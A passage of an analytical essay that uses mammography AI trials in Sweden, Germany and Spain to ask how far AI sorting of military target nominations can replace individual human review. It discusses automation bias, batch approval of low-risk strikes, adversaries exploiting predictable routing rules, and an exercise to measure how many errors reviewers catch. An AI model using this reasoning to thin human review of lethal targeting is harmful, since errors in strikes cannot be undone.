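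The trial can't isolate the effect of sorting, because the software also marked suspicious spots on scans that scored 8 or more. Radiologists viewed these marks after their own first reading, and the marks may have helped them find some of the additional cancers. A targeting queue that only sorted nominations would not have that benefit.

### The German study

*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) covers about 462,000 women at 12 German sites. Two radiologists read every scan and chose whether to use AI. After statistical adjustment, the cancer detection rate was 6.7 per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without, an increase of 17.6 percent, while the share of women called back hardly changed. The study was not randomised, and some of the researchers worked for Vara, which makes the software.

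The software attached a "normal" tag to scans that looked harmless. Radiologists spent a median of 16 seconds on those and 30 seconds on scans without a tag. Scans with the "normal" tag may be quicker to read anyway, so the times alone don't show that the tag made anyone careless.

The cancer counts allow a better comparison because the software also classified the scans in the group without AI support. Among scans it classified as "normal", radiologists with AI support found 20 cancers in 154,891 scans (1.3 per 10,000), while those without it found 25 in 107,164 (2.3 per 10,000). The lower rate with AI support would fit the idea that radiologists pay less attention to scans labeled "normal".

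However, the evidence that the tag made radiologists less attentive is suggestive at best. Both groups referred about 5 percent of these scans for a joint discussion, so the tag did not make radiologists raise fewer doubts. The comparison also included only 45 cancers, and some radiologists chose their software after seeing the tag.

The software handled suspicious scans differently, raising an alert only after a radiologist had judged the scan harmless. Radiologists saw 2,233 alerts, spent a median of 99 seconds on these scans and changed their assessment in 1,077 cases, which led to 204 cancer diagnoses. They rejected the other 1,156 alerts, and Eisemann and colleagues do not yet know how many of those women had cancer.

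A targeting cell could copy this order by having the reviewer record what the object appears to be before seeing the software's label and the trigger for the escalation. This would take longer, but the reviewer would form an independent opinion, which the process otherwise lacks.

### How much carries over to targeting

In both programmes at least one radiologist read every scan. The Swedish rule cut the number of readers for low-risk scans from two to one, whereas batch approval cuts the number of people who review each low-risk target from one to none. The Swedish result therefore supports giving risky cases extra scrutiny, but it doesn't establish that the other cases can safely go without individual review. According to AJMC, the trial's lead author thinks screening still needs at least one radiologist.

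A Spanish trial came closer to testing a batch tier. AuntMinnie's *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* reports on 31,301 women whose scans went through two procedures in parallel. In one, the AI passed low-risk scans as normal with no human reading. In the other, two radiologists read every scan as usual, so no woman depended on the AI alone. The AI procedure cut the workload by 63.6 percent and raised cancer detection from 6.3 to 7.3 per 1,000, though more women were called back. A military could likewise run a routing rule alongside full individual review before relying on it.

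Doctors could also find out who was right, because biopsies confirmed the cancers and registries revealed many that screening had missed. A reviewer who wrongly approves a strike may never learn of the mistake, and so can't improve. A strike also can't be undone, whereas a woman called back after screening has more tests before anyone operates.

Nobody was trying to deceive the radiologists, either, whereas an enemy can use decoys and exploit a predictable routing rule.

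The Swedish researchers published their threshold and relied on earlier tests of the same software, in which 87 to 90 percent of the cancers found at screening had scored 10. They could have stopped the trial if detection had fallen to 3 per 1,000 women. A threshold may still need adjusting in use. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports that the data shifted when the British health service deployed a system live, and that staff had to recalibrate its threshold.

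Workload is another difference. Most of the Swedish radiologists read thousands of scans a year, and the trial gave them fewer readings to do. Wartime reviewers may have more cases than before, many from places they do not know.

### Measuring review under wartime load

No military has published how often its reviewers catch errors in escalated targets during a war. The experiments don't supply that rate either, because none combined trained reviewers, real intelligence files and a queue that grew faster than the reviewers could clear it. So nobody can tell whether real review would reach even the 48 percent catch rate that sorting needs in the invented example.

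An exercise could provide a first estimate of the share of errors that reviewers catch. Organisers could hide 100 wrong nominations in the escalation queue, including outdated entries and correct labels that invite a false conclusion, and match the pace of the first days in Iran. If reviewers caught 70 of the 100, the true rate would probably lie between about 60 and 80 percent. Organisers could also remove the warning labels from half the cases to test whether the labels help. Reviewers who know they are in an exercise may look harder than they would in a war, so a high catch rate would be weaker evidence than a low one.
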